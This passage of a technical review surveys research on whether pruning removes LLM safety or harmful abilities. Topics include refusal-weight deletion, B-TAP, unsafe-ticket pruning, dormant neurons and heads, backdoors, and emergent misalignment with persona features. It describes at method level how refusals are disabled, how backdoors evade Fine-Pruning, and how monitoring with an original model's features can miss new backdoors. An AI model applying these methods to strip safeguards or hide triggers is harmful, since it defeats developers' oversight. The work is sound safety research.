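Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the best-known evidence against the first claim in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They computed the SNIP score of every weight in Llama2-7B-chat twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then deleted weights that scored highly on refusals but not on ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3% of the model's weights this way raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, from 0 to over 90%.

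Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the full model. Guessing would give about 37.5%, so the model could have lost up to two-fifths of its above-chance accuracy. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those also needed to follow ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%.

These results don't show that ordinary pruning would delete the same weights. The edit excluded only the weights that ranked in about the top 5% on ordinary instructions. The weights it deleted could rank anywhere in the other 95%, so a method that deletes the lowest half might keep some of them.

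*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for larger components, neurons, each defined as one row or column of a weight matrix. It calls a neuron a safety neuron if switching it off changes the model's internal activity by more than a set threshold on every harmful query in a collection. The table shows the effect of switching off about 0.5% of neurons. The harm columns give the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests, and the accuracy columns give the average score on an exam and a mathematics test.

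| Model | Harm, full (%) | Harm, random neurons off | Harm, safety neurons off | Accuracy, full (%) | Accuracy, safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 | 50.3 |

The harm score jumped when about 0.3% of neurons were turned off in Llama2-7B-Chat and about 0.1% in Mistral 7B. A developer who finds that a lightly pruned model still refuses harmful requests therefore can't assume that slightly heavier pruning is also safe.

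Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that the safety neurons for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. They conclude that safety doesn't transfer between languages. Low overlap is weak evidence for this, because different parts of a model can do the same job. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled refusal in Llama 3.1 8B by two methods. The resulting behaviour was similar, but the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by only 0.02%. Even so, pruning could damage refusals in Thai more than in English, and an English test wouldn't detect this.

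### Safety after ordinary compression

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, express the gap in the first claim as

$$L(f_\theta) \approx L(f_{\hat\theta}) \;\not\Rightarrow\; S(f_\theta) \approx S(f_{\hat\theta}),$$

where $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are the weights before and after compression, $L$ is the loss on ordinary tasks and $S$ is a safety property, such as resistance to attack. They call a change in $S$ security drift, and note that it can go in either direction.

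Pruning has mostly made models less safe. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from two chat models and tested them on 100 harmful requests, sent both directly and with an adversarial suffix (extra text designed to defeat refusals). The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The direct and suffix tests used different prompt formats, so results can only be compared within a column.

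| Model | Pruning method and calibration data | Direct requests | With a suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 16 | 9 |
| | Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17 | 24 |
| | magnitude | 60 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 1 | 1 |
| | Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4 | 13 |

Someone who tested the Wanda-pruned Llama 2 only with direct requests would see the rate rise from 16% to 17% and conclude that its safety was intact. When a suffix is added to the requests, the rate rises from 9% to 24% if the calibration data are ordinary instructions. Calibrating on refusals reduced the damage, but those refusals came from the same collection as the test requests, so they may protect the model less well against other requests.

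Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. Adding activity along it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing that activity makes it comply with harmful ones. Chhabra and Khalili looked for this direction in their compressed models. Every model still had one, but in most of the pruned models the best place to find it had moved to a different layer or token. Chhabra and Khalili link this change to the loss of safety. The link looks weak in Llama 3, where the direction moved after calibration on refusals but not after calibration on ordinary instructions, yet the model calibrated on ordinary instructions lost more safety.

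Ordinary performance is a poor guide to which pruned model is safest. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights from Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as well as text. Its average score on two ordinary tests fell from 90.8 to between 87.3 and 88.7, depending on the pruning method. The attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 14.5% with Wanda and 6.4% with SNIP, but only to 3.1% with SparseGPT, which had the lowest score on the ordinary tests. The researchers also pruned five other vision-language models with Wanda, and all five became less safe, by 3 to 15 points.

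They then restored fewer than two of every 10,000 deleted weights in each of the six models, choosing ones that scored highly on refusals and had narrowly missed the cutoff on ordinary data. This recovered all of the lost safety in one model, which had lost only 3 points, and between 15% and 37% of it in the other five. Unlike the experiments of Wei and colleagues, this shows that an ordinary pruning method deletes weights that support refusals. Most of the damage remained in the other five models, so the loss of many other weights probably contributed too.

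Pruning can also weaken a model's refusals while preserving the parts it needs for ordinary tasks. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, ranked the parts that two models used to answer questions about colours and sizes in pictures. After Wanda pruning, 72% to 76% of the 25 most important parts were also in the original top 25. But pruning sharply reduced genuine refusals on a benchmark that pairs harmful inputs with matched harmless ones, so that a model can't appear safe by refusing everything.

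Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites two studies of quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision instead of deleting them. In one, 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In the other, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. If refusals behave similarly, testing with borderline requests will reveal more changes than testing with blatant ones.

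*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrates that someone can build a model that behaves well until a user prunes it. The pruning method scores the weights that suppress the bad behaviour as unimportant and removes them. A low importance score is therefore no evidence that a weight is irrelevant to safety, and safety tests of the original model don't show that the pruned one is safe.

### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

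The second claim needs a method that finds harmful abilities instead of refusals. Orgad and colleagues developed one called B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning). They begin with 412 harmful requests and have a version of the model with its refusals disabled answer them. They then give each weight $w$ the score

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}}\left[\,w\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}\right],$$

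where $D_{\text{harm}}$ is this set of requests and answers, and $L(x)$ is the loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model considers that answer unlikely.

This is the SNIP score with its sign kept. A negative score means deleting the weight makes the harmful answer less likely. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.1 has a score of −0.2, and deleting it raises the loss by about 0.2. A positive score means deleting the weight makes harmful answers more likely, and B-TAP keeps it. Because the score is an average, a weight's opposite effects on different answers can cancel, and B-TAP then misses the weight.

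In the next step, Orgad and colleagues score every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, because a large effect in either direction is a reason to keep a weight. They delete the set difference

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) - S_{\text{ordinary}}(p),$$

where $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the fraction $q$ of weights that most support harmful answers, and $S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$ is the fraction $p$ that matter most for ordinary instructions. They choose $p$ and $q$ on separate validation data, trading harmfulness against accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

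The resulting set contains 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random weights of similar size from each weight matrix, which had almost no effect on harmful answers or ordinary performance. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmful answers, but by less, so the top-ranked weights matter most but others also contribute.

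### Testing with refusals disabled

To check whether the models were unable to answer or only refusing, Orgad and colleagues tried two ways of bypassing refusal. One uses the prompt to push the model to continue as if it had already agreed. The other deletes the weights responsible for refusal. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail, so a vague answer gets a low score even if it isn't a refusal.

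The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve while losing at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Model | Reduction with the prompt bypass (%) | Reduction with both bypasses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 90.4 | 39.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
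| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0 | 94.1 |

With only the prompt bypass, pruning seems to work well on all of these models. With refusals disabled too, more than half of the effect disappears in Mistral and the earlier OLMo checkpoint, so much of the apparent success in those two models was extra refusal. Mistral had no explicit safety training, and OLMo's result improved after its developers trained it to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates the weights behind harmful answers in a small set that pruning can remove separately, though they say confirming this would take a controlled training experiment.

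These percentages are optimistic, because the test requests came from the same collection as the requests used for scoring, and the table reports the best setting for each model. The method did less well on 150 requests from another collection, again with both bypasses. Pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B), and the 32B score is hard to reconcile with a claim that the ability is gone.

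The deleted weights also seem to work together. In Qwen 14B, deleting only the selected weights in the first half of the layers left a score of 0.70, and deleting only those in the second half left 0.63. Deleting both sets lowered it to 0.13. One would expect this if each half can partly compensate for the loss of the other, like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. By contrast, deleting the refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal in all three models.

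### Transfer to other harms, languages and attacks

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harmful answers depend on the same weights. They pruned weights selected using one category, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, excluding requests that belonged to both. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair of categories. The weights selected for different categories overlapped considerably but had almost no overlap with those selected for factual questions.

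The effect also carried over to other languages. In one attack that combined translation with instructions to ignore safety rules, Llama's average score over ten languages fell from 0.238 to 0.001. This need not conflict with the language-specific safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues found, because those neurons support refusals, while B-TAP targets the production of harmful answers. However, the models could still refuse in this test, so the low scores may partly reflect more frequent refusals.

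An attack that fills a long prompt with examples of compliance was more successful. With 256 examples, the full Llama model scored 0.425 and the pruned one 0.239. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the full one (0.245 against 0.218). The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 however many examples the prompt contained. Resistance to one bypass is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to another, even in the same model.

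### A method that can't remove every ability

Orgad and colleagues also used B-TAP to try to remove factual knowledge, because if it could cleanly remove any ability, its success with harmful answers would reveal little about how models store them. In all three main models, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They conclude that harmful answers depend on a more specialised set of weights than factual recall does. One comparison can't establish how unusual this is, and they don't claim that harmfulness is the only separable ability.

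They describe the deleted weights as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. A model that keeps only those weights collapses, because producing a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and everything else writing involves. "Necessary" is a strong word, since some harmful answers survive the deletion and further training brings back many more.

The side effects fall mostly on topics close to the ones the model learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions about personal finance. The full Llama model refused 2.3% of them, and the pruned one refused 70.1%. After pruning, Qwen 14B still answered nearly all of them but began apologising in 73% of its replies. Eswar and colleagues saw a similar rise in refusals after their edits, also on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

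Orgad and colleagues report that the pruned models can still recognise harmful requests and explain what is wrong with them. This is broadly true, but pruning made Llama worse at judging harmless requests. When asked whether a harmless request was harmful, the full model wrongly answered yes 2% of the time, and the pruned model did so 32% of the time.

### Fine-tuning brings much of it back

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned full and pruned models on such instructions, then sent them harmful requests. Lower scores are safer, and the full Llama model scored 0.300 while the pruned one scored 0.036. The benefit was smaller in Qwen 32B, where the full model scored 0.224 and the pruned one 0.153. Pruning did not reliably prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model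 misbehave more widely.

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful output. In five pairs of answers chosen as illustrations, the full Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.73, and the pruned one had 0.66. These scores overstate the recovery, because some of the pruned model's answers had the right format but no usable content. A second language model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. The full models' median rating was 9 out of 10, while the pruned models received more ratings between 1 and 4.

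Pruning therefore left enough knowledge in place that a small amount of training made much of it usable again. Orgad and colleagues accept this and present B-TAP as a way to study models, not as a defence ready for use.

### Unsafe tickets

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, make a stronger practical claim. They borrow the idea of lottery tickets and argue that models contain sparse sub-networks responsible for unsafe behaviour, which one can delete. They collect the model's own answers, have a classifier label them safe or unsafe, and compute Wanda scores on both sets. A weight's score is the ratio

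$$\frac{|w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert}{|w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{\text{safe}} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $X_j$ lists the activity of the weight's input while the model writes its answers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The weight's size cancels apart from $\epsilon$, so the score measures how much more active an input is during unsafe answers. It does not directly measure the weight's effect on the output. To compensate, Si and colleagues prune in steps, try several candidates at each step, and keep those that make unsafe answers less likely without making safe ones less likely too. They stop after deleting about 3% of the weights, which is thousands of times B-TAP's share.

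The table gives results before and after pruning. The harmless requests look suspicious. Another language model rated helpfulness out of 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.17 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.33 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.83 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
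| Gemma 7B | 5.67 → 1.00 | 42.5 → 65.0 | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, further fine-tuned | 20.2 → 3.67 | 43.0 → 24.3 | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe answers fall sharply in every model after pruning, but the loss of utility is larger than the "minimal utility loss" that Si and colleagues describe. Mistral-7B refuses twice as many harmless requests, and every model becomes less helpful.

The method for counting unsafe answers may make the pruned models look safer than they are. An answer counts as unsafe only if the classifier flags it and it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The list includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer that also warns that the act is illegal would count as safe. If pruning makes a model add more of these warnings, the unsafe count falls even when the harmful content stays.

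They tested several kinds of shift. Pruning reduced the success rates of four prompt attacks on Mistral-7B from 46–54% to 1–22%. It also worked on a version with 8-bit weights and on a model that accepts images. The weakest result was for Llama 3, where one attack still succeeded 43% of the time, down from 68%.

However, they did not disable refusals or fine-tune the pruned models on harmful examples, which are the most important tests of a claim that a sub-network is responsible for harm. In their own analysis, pruning raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2% and made the first token of an unsafe answer much less likely. In the B-TAP experiments, a later version of the same Mistral model was one of the two that lost most of the benefit once refusals were disabled. The two methods delete different weights, so these results don't prove that pruning mostly strengthened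 Mistral-7B's refusals, but they are a good reason to suspect it.

### What a developer can claim

Good accuracy after ordinary compression doesn't show whether a model is safe. A developer can test safety by sending the same harmful requests to the original and pruned models. The results can support a claim that compliance rose by no more than a stated amount, but only for the languages and attacks tested. The fewer requests in the test, the larger that amount has to be. Even if a model complies with none of 100 requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer also needs to report how often the models refuse harmless requests, and to repeat the tests if the pruning level or calibration data change.

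The unsafe tickets results support the claim that a pruned model gives fewer unsafe answers to the kinds of prompt tested, though pruning also made answers less helpful and, in most models, increased refusals. That may be enough for a company that hosts the model itself and doesn't let customers change its weights. But the results don't justify saying that the company has removed the sub-network that produces harm.

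B-TAP supports the stronger claim that, in some safety-trained models, deleting particular weights makes harmful answers less frequent or less useful even when the model can't refuse. The effect has to be measured on requests outside the collection used to choose the weights, where it was about half for Llama. A developer can't claim on this evidence that the harmful ability is gone from a model whose weights anyone can download, because 30 examples were enough to bring much of it back.

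## Neurons and features that stay silent until a trigger or fine-tuning

People who look for leftover abilities often start with silent components, which produce little or no output on ordinary inputs. One example of a leftover ability is giving harmful answers, which Orgad and colleagues restored with 30 examples. The usual measures of silence don't distinguish a useless component from one that responds only to inputs missing from the sample.

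### Three measures of silence

Researchers measure silence by how often a component's output $a_c(x)$ is nonzero, how large that output is, or what happens when they ablate the component:

$$p_D(c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[a_c(x) \neq 0], \qquad m_D(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|a_c(x)|, \qquad I_D(c).$$

If a component is never active on a sample, its average size there is zero, and zero ablation has no effect because the component's value is already zero. But a component whose ablation has no effect may still be active. In the alarm network, removing any one of five units has no effect on $D$, but only the gas unit is silent on $D$. The other four are active in half of the cases.

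Averages also hide rare activity. A neuron that outputs 50 on one token in a million and 0 on the rest averages only 0.00005, so it would rank near the bottom by average output but near the top by largest output.

How often a neuron fires is also hard to define in newer models. Older models often use ReLU, so a neuron either fires or outputs exactly zero. Many newer ones use smooth functions such as SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives about −0.03 at $z = -5$ and is almost never exactly zero. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests that SiLU is the reason. If "dead" means an output of exactly zero, a low count in these models is weak evidence that few neurons are idle.

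### Neurons that never fire in a sample

For *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, court documents, medical abstracts and other text through the OPT models, which use ReLU. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

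Newer counts of dead neurons use other definitions. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trains models with a penalty on activity and counts a neuron as dead if it doesn't fire during one training step of about a million tokens. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied two models trained with Muon, a popular rule for turning gradients into weight updates. They call a neuron dead if its activity is below 5% of the layer's median and its share of the layer's updates is below 1% of the average share.

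| Model | What counts as dead | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion weights | never fired on over 20 million tokens | over 70% in some early layers |
| models trained with an activity penalty | never fired on about 1 million tokens | over 30% at the recommended setting |
| Rnj-1, 8.3 billion weights | weak activity and small updates | 1.1% overall, mostly in early layers |
| Laguna-XS.2, 33 billion weights | weak activity and small updates | about 28.5% of the first layer |

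These shares aren't comparable, partly because the samples differ in length. A neuron that fires on average once in 5 million tokens has an 82% chance of staying silent for 1 million tokens and a 2% chance for 20 million.

A neuron that never fires on 20 million test tokens may still fire on rare inputs. If tokens were independent draws, it could fire on up to one token in 6.7 million, at 95% confidence. That is up to 150 times a day in a service that processes a billion tokens a day. Tokens in real text are correlated, so the true limit is higher.

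Voita and colleagues say they can't rule out that their dead neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. Their other results make this plausible for some of the dead neurons, because many live neurons in the same half of the network are extremely selective. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that each respond to just a few tokens, usually forms of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. A neuron that responded only to forms of a much rarer word would look dead.

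The weights can sometimes show that a silent ReLU neuron can't fire on any text. A transformer usually normalises a neuron's input $x$, which limits its length to some value $R$. With incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$, the value passed to the ReLU is at most $\lVert w \rVert R + b$. If this bound is zero or negative, the neuron can never fire. A neuron with a positive bound may still never fire in practice.

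Dewulf and colleagues have better evidence that their dead neurons are idle. They ran Rnj-1 on four collections of text, two from the web, one of code and one of mathematics, and found between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons each time. At least 99.8% of them were the same. They suggest that these neurons never develop because Muon can keep giving small updates to neurons that already receive weak gradients. They describe the results as preliminary because someone looking only at a finished model can't easily tell a dead neuron from one that has settled on a stable feature. The four collections also wouldn't contain a trigger that an attacker had chosen.

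Silence on a few prompts is much weaker evidence that a neuron is inert. In a test of factual recall, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of inactive neurons stayed inactive across all the examples.

### Heads that work only on some kinds of text

An attention head can't switch off in the way a ReLU neuron does, because its attention weights have to add up to 1. Its output at token $i$ is

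$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is the information taken from that token. But the output can still be close to zero if the head puts nearly all its weight on a token whose $v_j$ is close to zero. This is usually the first token in the text, and researchers call it an attention sink.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer transformer on a simple task to show how this happens. The task uses strings drawn from an alphabet of 64 characters. Each character usually depends only on the one before it, but after a "t", an "e" or a space (the triggers), the model has to copy the character just before the trigger. The trained head attended to that character after a trigger, and otherwise attended to the first token and contributed almost nothing. On strings without triggers,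 the head would look inert.

They found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B. One head in layer 16 was dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia but clearly raised the loss on code. This head counts toward $S(D, D')$ when $D$ is Wikipedia and $D'$ is GitHub. They found many other heads whose activity depends on the kind of text, though the conditions were harder to describe.

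An attention sink is not a reliable sign that a head is idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures of inactivity, based on attention weights, the vectors $v_j$ or the head's output. They set each measure to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The attention-sink measure flagged at most 19% of the heads flagged by each of the other measures, except for a rescaled version of itself. The overlap expected by chance is about 10%.

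They then zeroed the flagged heads in 14 models while the models answered MMLU questions. On average, they could zero 4.6% of heads using the attention-sink measure before accuracy fell by more than 1%, compared with 12.2% using the best of the other measures for each model. For most models, the most reliable measure was the size of a head's output compared with the other heads in its layer.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each input, so this doesn't mean that an engineer could delete 12% of them. If a model had eight heads and each input left a different one idle, 12.5% of the heads would be idle on any given input, but the model would still need all eight.

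The share of heads counted as dead also depends on the threshold. *Softpick* (2025) studies a form of attention designed to avoid sinks, and reports that 9% of heads in a small model and 21% in a larger one were dead at the end of training. With a looser threshold of 0.01, the shares rose to 23% and 50%. Masking the dead heads harmed the small model much more than the larger one, so heads that count as dead can still matter.

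### Backdoors in silent neurons

Looking for silent neurons can help a defender who suspects that a model has a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except those with a particular sticker. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found that the neurons responsible for backdoors were often silent on clean images, which don't contain the trigger. Their defence, Fine-Pruning, starts by measuring each neuron's average activity on clean images and deleting the least active ones until accuracy begins to fall. Against ordinary backdoors, this pruning could remove the planted behaviour with little loss of accuracy.

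They also showed how an attacker could defeat this step by training the backdoor into neurons that are also active on clean images. The defender would then delete neurons that had nothing to do with the backdoor. So backdoor neurons are silent on clean images in some attacks but not in others.

Fine-Pruning therefore adds a second step, fine-tuning on clean images, which changes the shared neurons. Neither step is enough alone, and the reason is clear from the gradients. Take a ReLU neuron with input sum $z = w \cdot x + b$, output $h = \max(0, z)$ and outgoing weight $v$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal $vh$ that it sends on. Then

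$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = g\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} g\,v\,x & \text{if } z > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } z \le 0. \end{cases}$$

If the neuron is silent on every clean image, both gradients are zero, and fine-tuning on those images does not remove the backdoor. Pruning can remove this neuron but misses neurons that are active on those images, which fine-tuning can change. In some tests, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack's success rate to 0% while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.4%.

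Removing silent neurons supports claims only about backdoors that depend on those neurons. Silent neurons are also spare capacity that someone with access to the weights could repurpose.

### Why a trigger detector barely affects ordinary inputs

A detector doesn't need to be silent to go unnoticed. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analysed a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of

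$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\, t^2 + c,$$

where $t$ measures how far the input lies along the direction of the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to a small fraction $\pi$ of the training examples from one class and gives them the other class's label. They scale $t$ so that its variance within each class is 1, and the trigger adds $A$ to it.

Without poisoned examples, training sets $\beta$ to zero and the model has no detector. With them, and with a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, training gives approximately

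$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2,$$

where $S$ is the distance from each class's centre to the boundary, in units of the noise. On an average clean input $t^2$ is 1, so the detector changes the score by $\beta/2$. On a triggered input $t^2$ is about $A^2$, so the change is $A^2$ times as large. For example, with $S = 1.5$, $A = 5$ and $\pi = 0.001$, the detector lowers the score by about 0.01 on a clean input and 0.26 on a triggered one. More poisoned examples or a stronger trigger widen the gap until most triggered inputs end up in the wrong class.

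Clean accuracy changes even less than the scores do. Poisoning moves one clean class slightly closer to the boundary and the other slightly further away, so the extra errors in one nearly cancel the errors avoided in the other. The remaining change in accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, so halving the number of poisoned examples cuts it to a quarter. Accuracy within each class changes in proportion to $\pi$, so a tester who checked each class separately would be more likely to notice, though the change is still tiny.

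These predictions held on data generated to match the statistics of real images. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time when the model had the squared term and 15% of the time without it. Clean accuracy stayed the same in both cases.

The quantity $t$ varies on clean inputs as much as any other direction, so a search for silent parts wouldn't single it out. Ablating the squared term would barely change clean accuracy, but the same is true of many harmless parts. The theory shows that even a very simple model can behave normally on clean data and still contain a working trigger detector. It covers only one neuron with an idealised detector direction, so it doesn't show that large networks store their backdoors this way.

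### Features that fine-tuning makes more active

Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal. For example, fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can lead to emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the base model, the version before chat training. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then examined the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most.

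Ten of these features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. In the chat model, before any training on bad advice, it was strongly active on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethical limits, and only slightly active on harmless instructions. Its peak activity separated these two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.96.

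The feature's rise in activity after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. With 5% bad examples in the training data, its activity had already increased substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score had risen above zero by the time the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

To test whether the feature causes misalignment, they steered the models by adding or subtracting activity along the feature's direction. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the misaligned models. Adding it also made all the bad-advice training sets easier to predict and almost all the good-advice sets harder. This explains why training on bad advice would increase the feature's activity, since the increase lowers the loss.

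Misbehaviour can almost disappear while the toxic persona feature remains unusually active. In a model trained on insecure code, a little further training on correct health advice reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. The feature became less active but stayed above its original level. Testing only the model's answers would miss this extra activity, although Wang and colleagues don't show that it makes the model easier to misalign again.

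Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In three of the models, they also tried steering with randomly chosen features whose activity had risen. These almost never produced misaligned answers, whereas about a fifth of the features they picked by meaning did.

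How much a feature's activity rose did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. Changes in activity can therefore identify candidates, but only an intervention can show which ones matter. The features that best caused misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned models, so a feature may be able to cause a behaviour without being its cause in a particular model.

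### Deleting weights before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues deleted weights before fine-tuning, instead of steering the model's activity while it runs. They first fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and collected their answers. Using B-TAP, they found weights that supported such answers but mattered little for ordinary instructions. They deleted these weights from the original model and then fine-tuned it on bad advice.

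In every combination of model and subject tested, the pruned models still learned to give the narrow kind of bad advice but became less misaligned on other subjects than unpruned models did. Deleting weights chosen using one subject often also reduced the spread of misalignment from another, and pruning largely preserved general performance. Deleting random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce the spread.

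In the experiment, the deleted weights seemed to matter little for general tasks, but they influenced what the model would learn from later training. Ordinary importance scores miss this influence because testing the finished model on general tasks can't measure it.

The pruned models succeeded on the narrow task, so it is unlikely that learning less from the fine-tuning is the whole explanation, though they could have learned the task less thoroughly. The persona results suggest another explanation, that the deleted weights help activate persona features. Measuring whether those features still become more active when the pruned model is fine-tuned would help check this.

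### Telling an existing feature from a new one

If a feature is more active after fine-tuning, the training may have amplified something already there or created something new. The size of the increase doesn't show which happened, because a feature that goes from 0 to 1 increases as much as one that goes from 5 to 6. The evidence in Vetter and colleagues is even less direct, because they compare models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice. A feature could differ between the two because bad advice raised its activity or because good advice lowered it.

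Tests on the original model give better evidence. The earlier layers can already produce the feature if some natural input activates it there, and the later layers can already use it if steering with it changes the original model's behaviour. Both tests are necessary, because steering alone can't show that the model ever used the feature. In the alarm network, forcing the gas unit on would raise the alarm even with the gas sensor disconnected. The toxic persona feature passes both tests, which is strong evidence that it existed before the fine-tuning.

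The trigger detector in Seddik and Seddik's model is clearly a new part, because its weight $\beta$ is exactly zero when there are no poisoned examples. The clean model therefore has nothing for the trigger to activate. Researchers can rarely retrain a large model without the suspicious data, but if they know the trigger, they can compare the model with an earlier version on the same triggered inputs.

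The search method can also bias the answer. A sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model represents the fine-tuned model's activity using features learned from the original. It is good at finding old features that have become more active, but it may split a new feature among several old ones or miss it. Wang and colleagues expected their short fine-tuning runs to leave the model's internal features largely unchanged. They suggest that longer training may need other tools, such as crosscoders, which can learn one set of features from both versions of a model. Someone who monitors a fine-tuned model using only the original model's features could therefore overlook a backdoor that the fine-tuning created.

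## Relearning tests after unlearning

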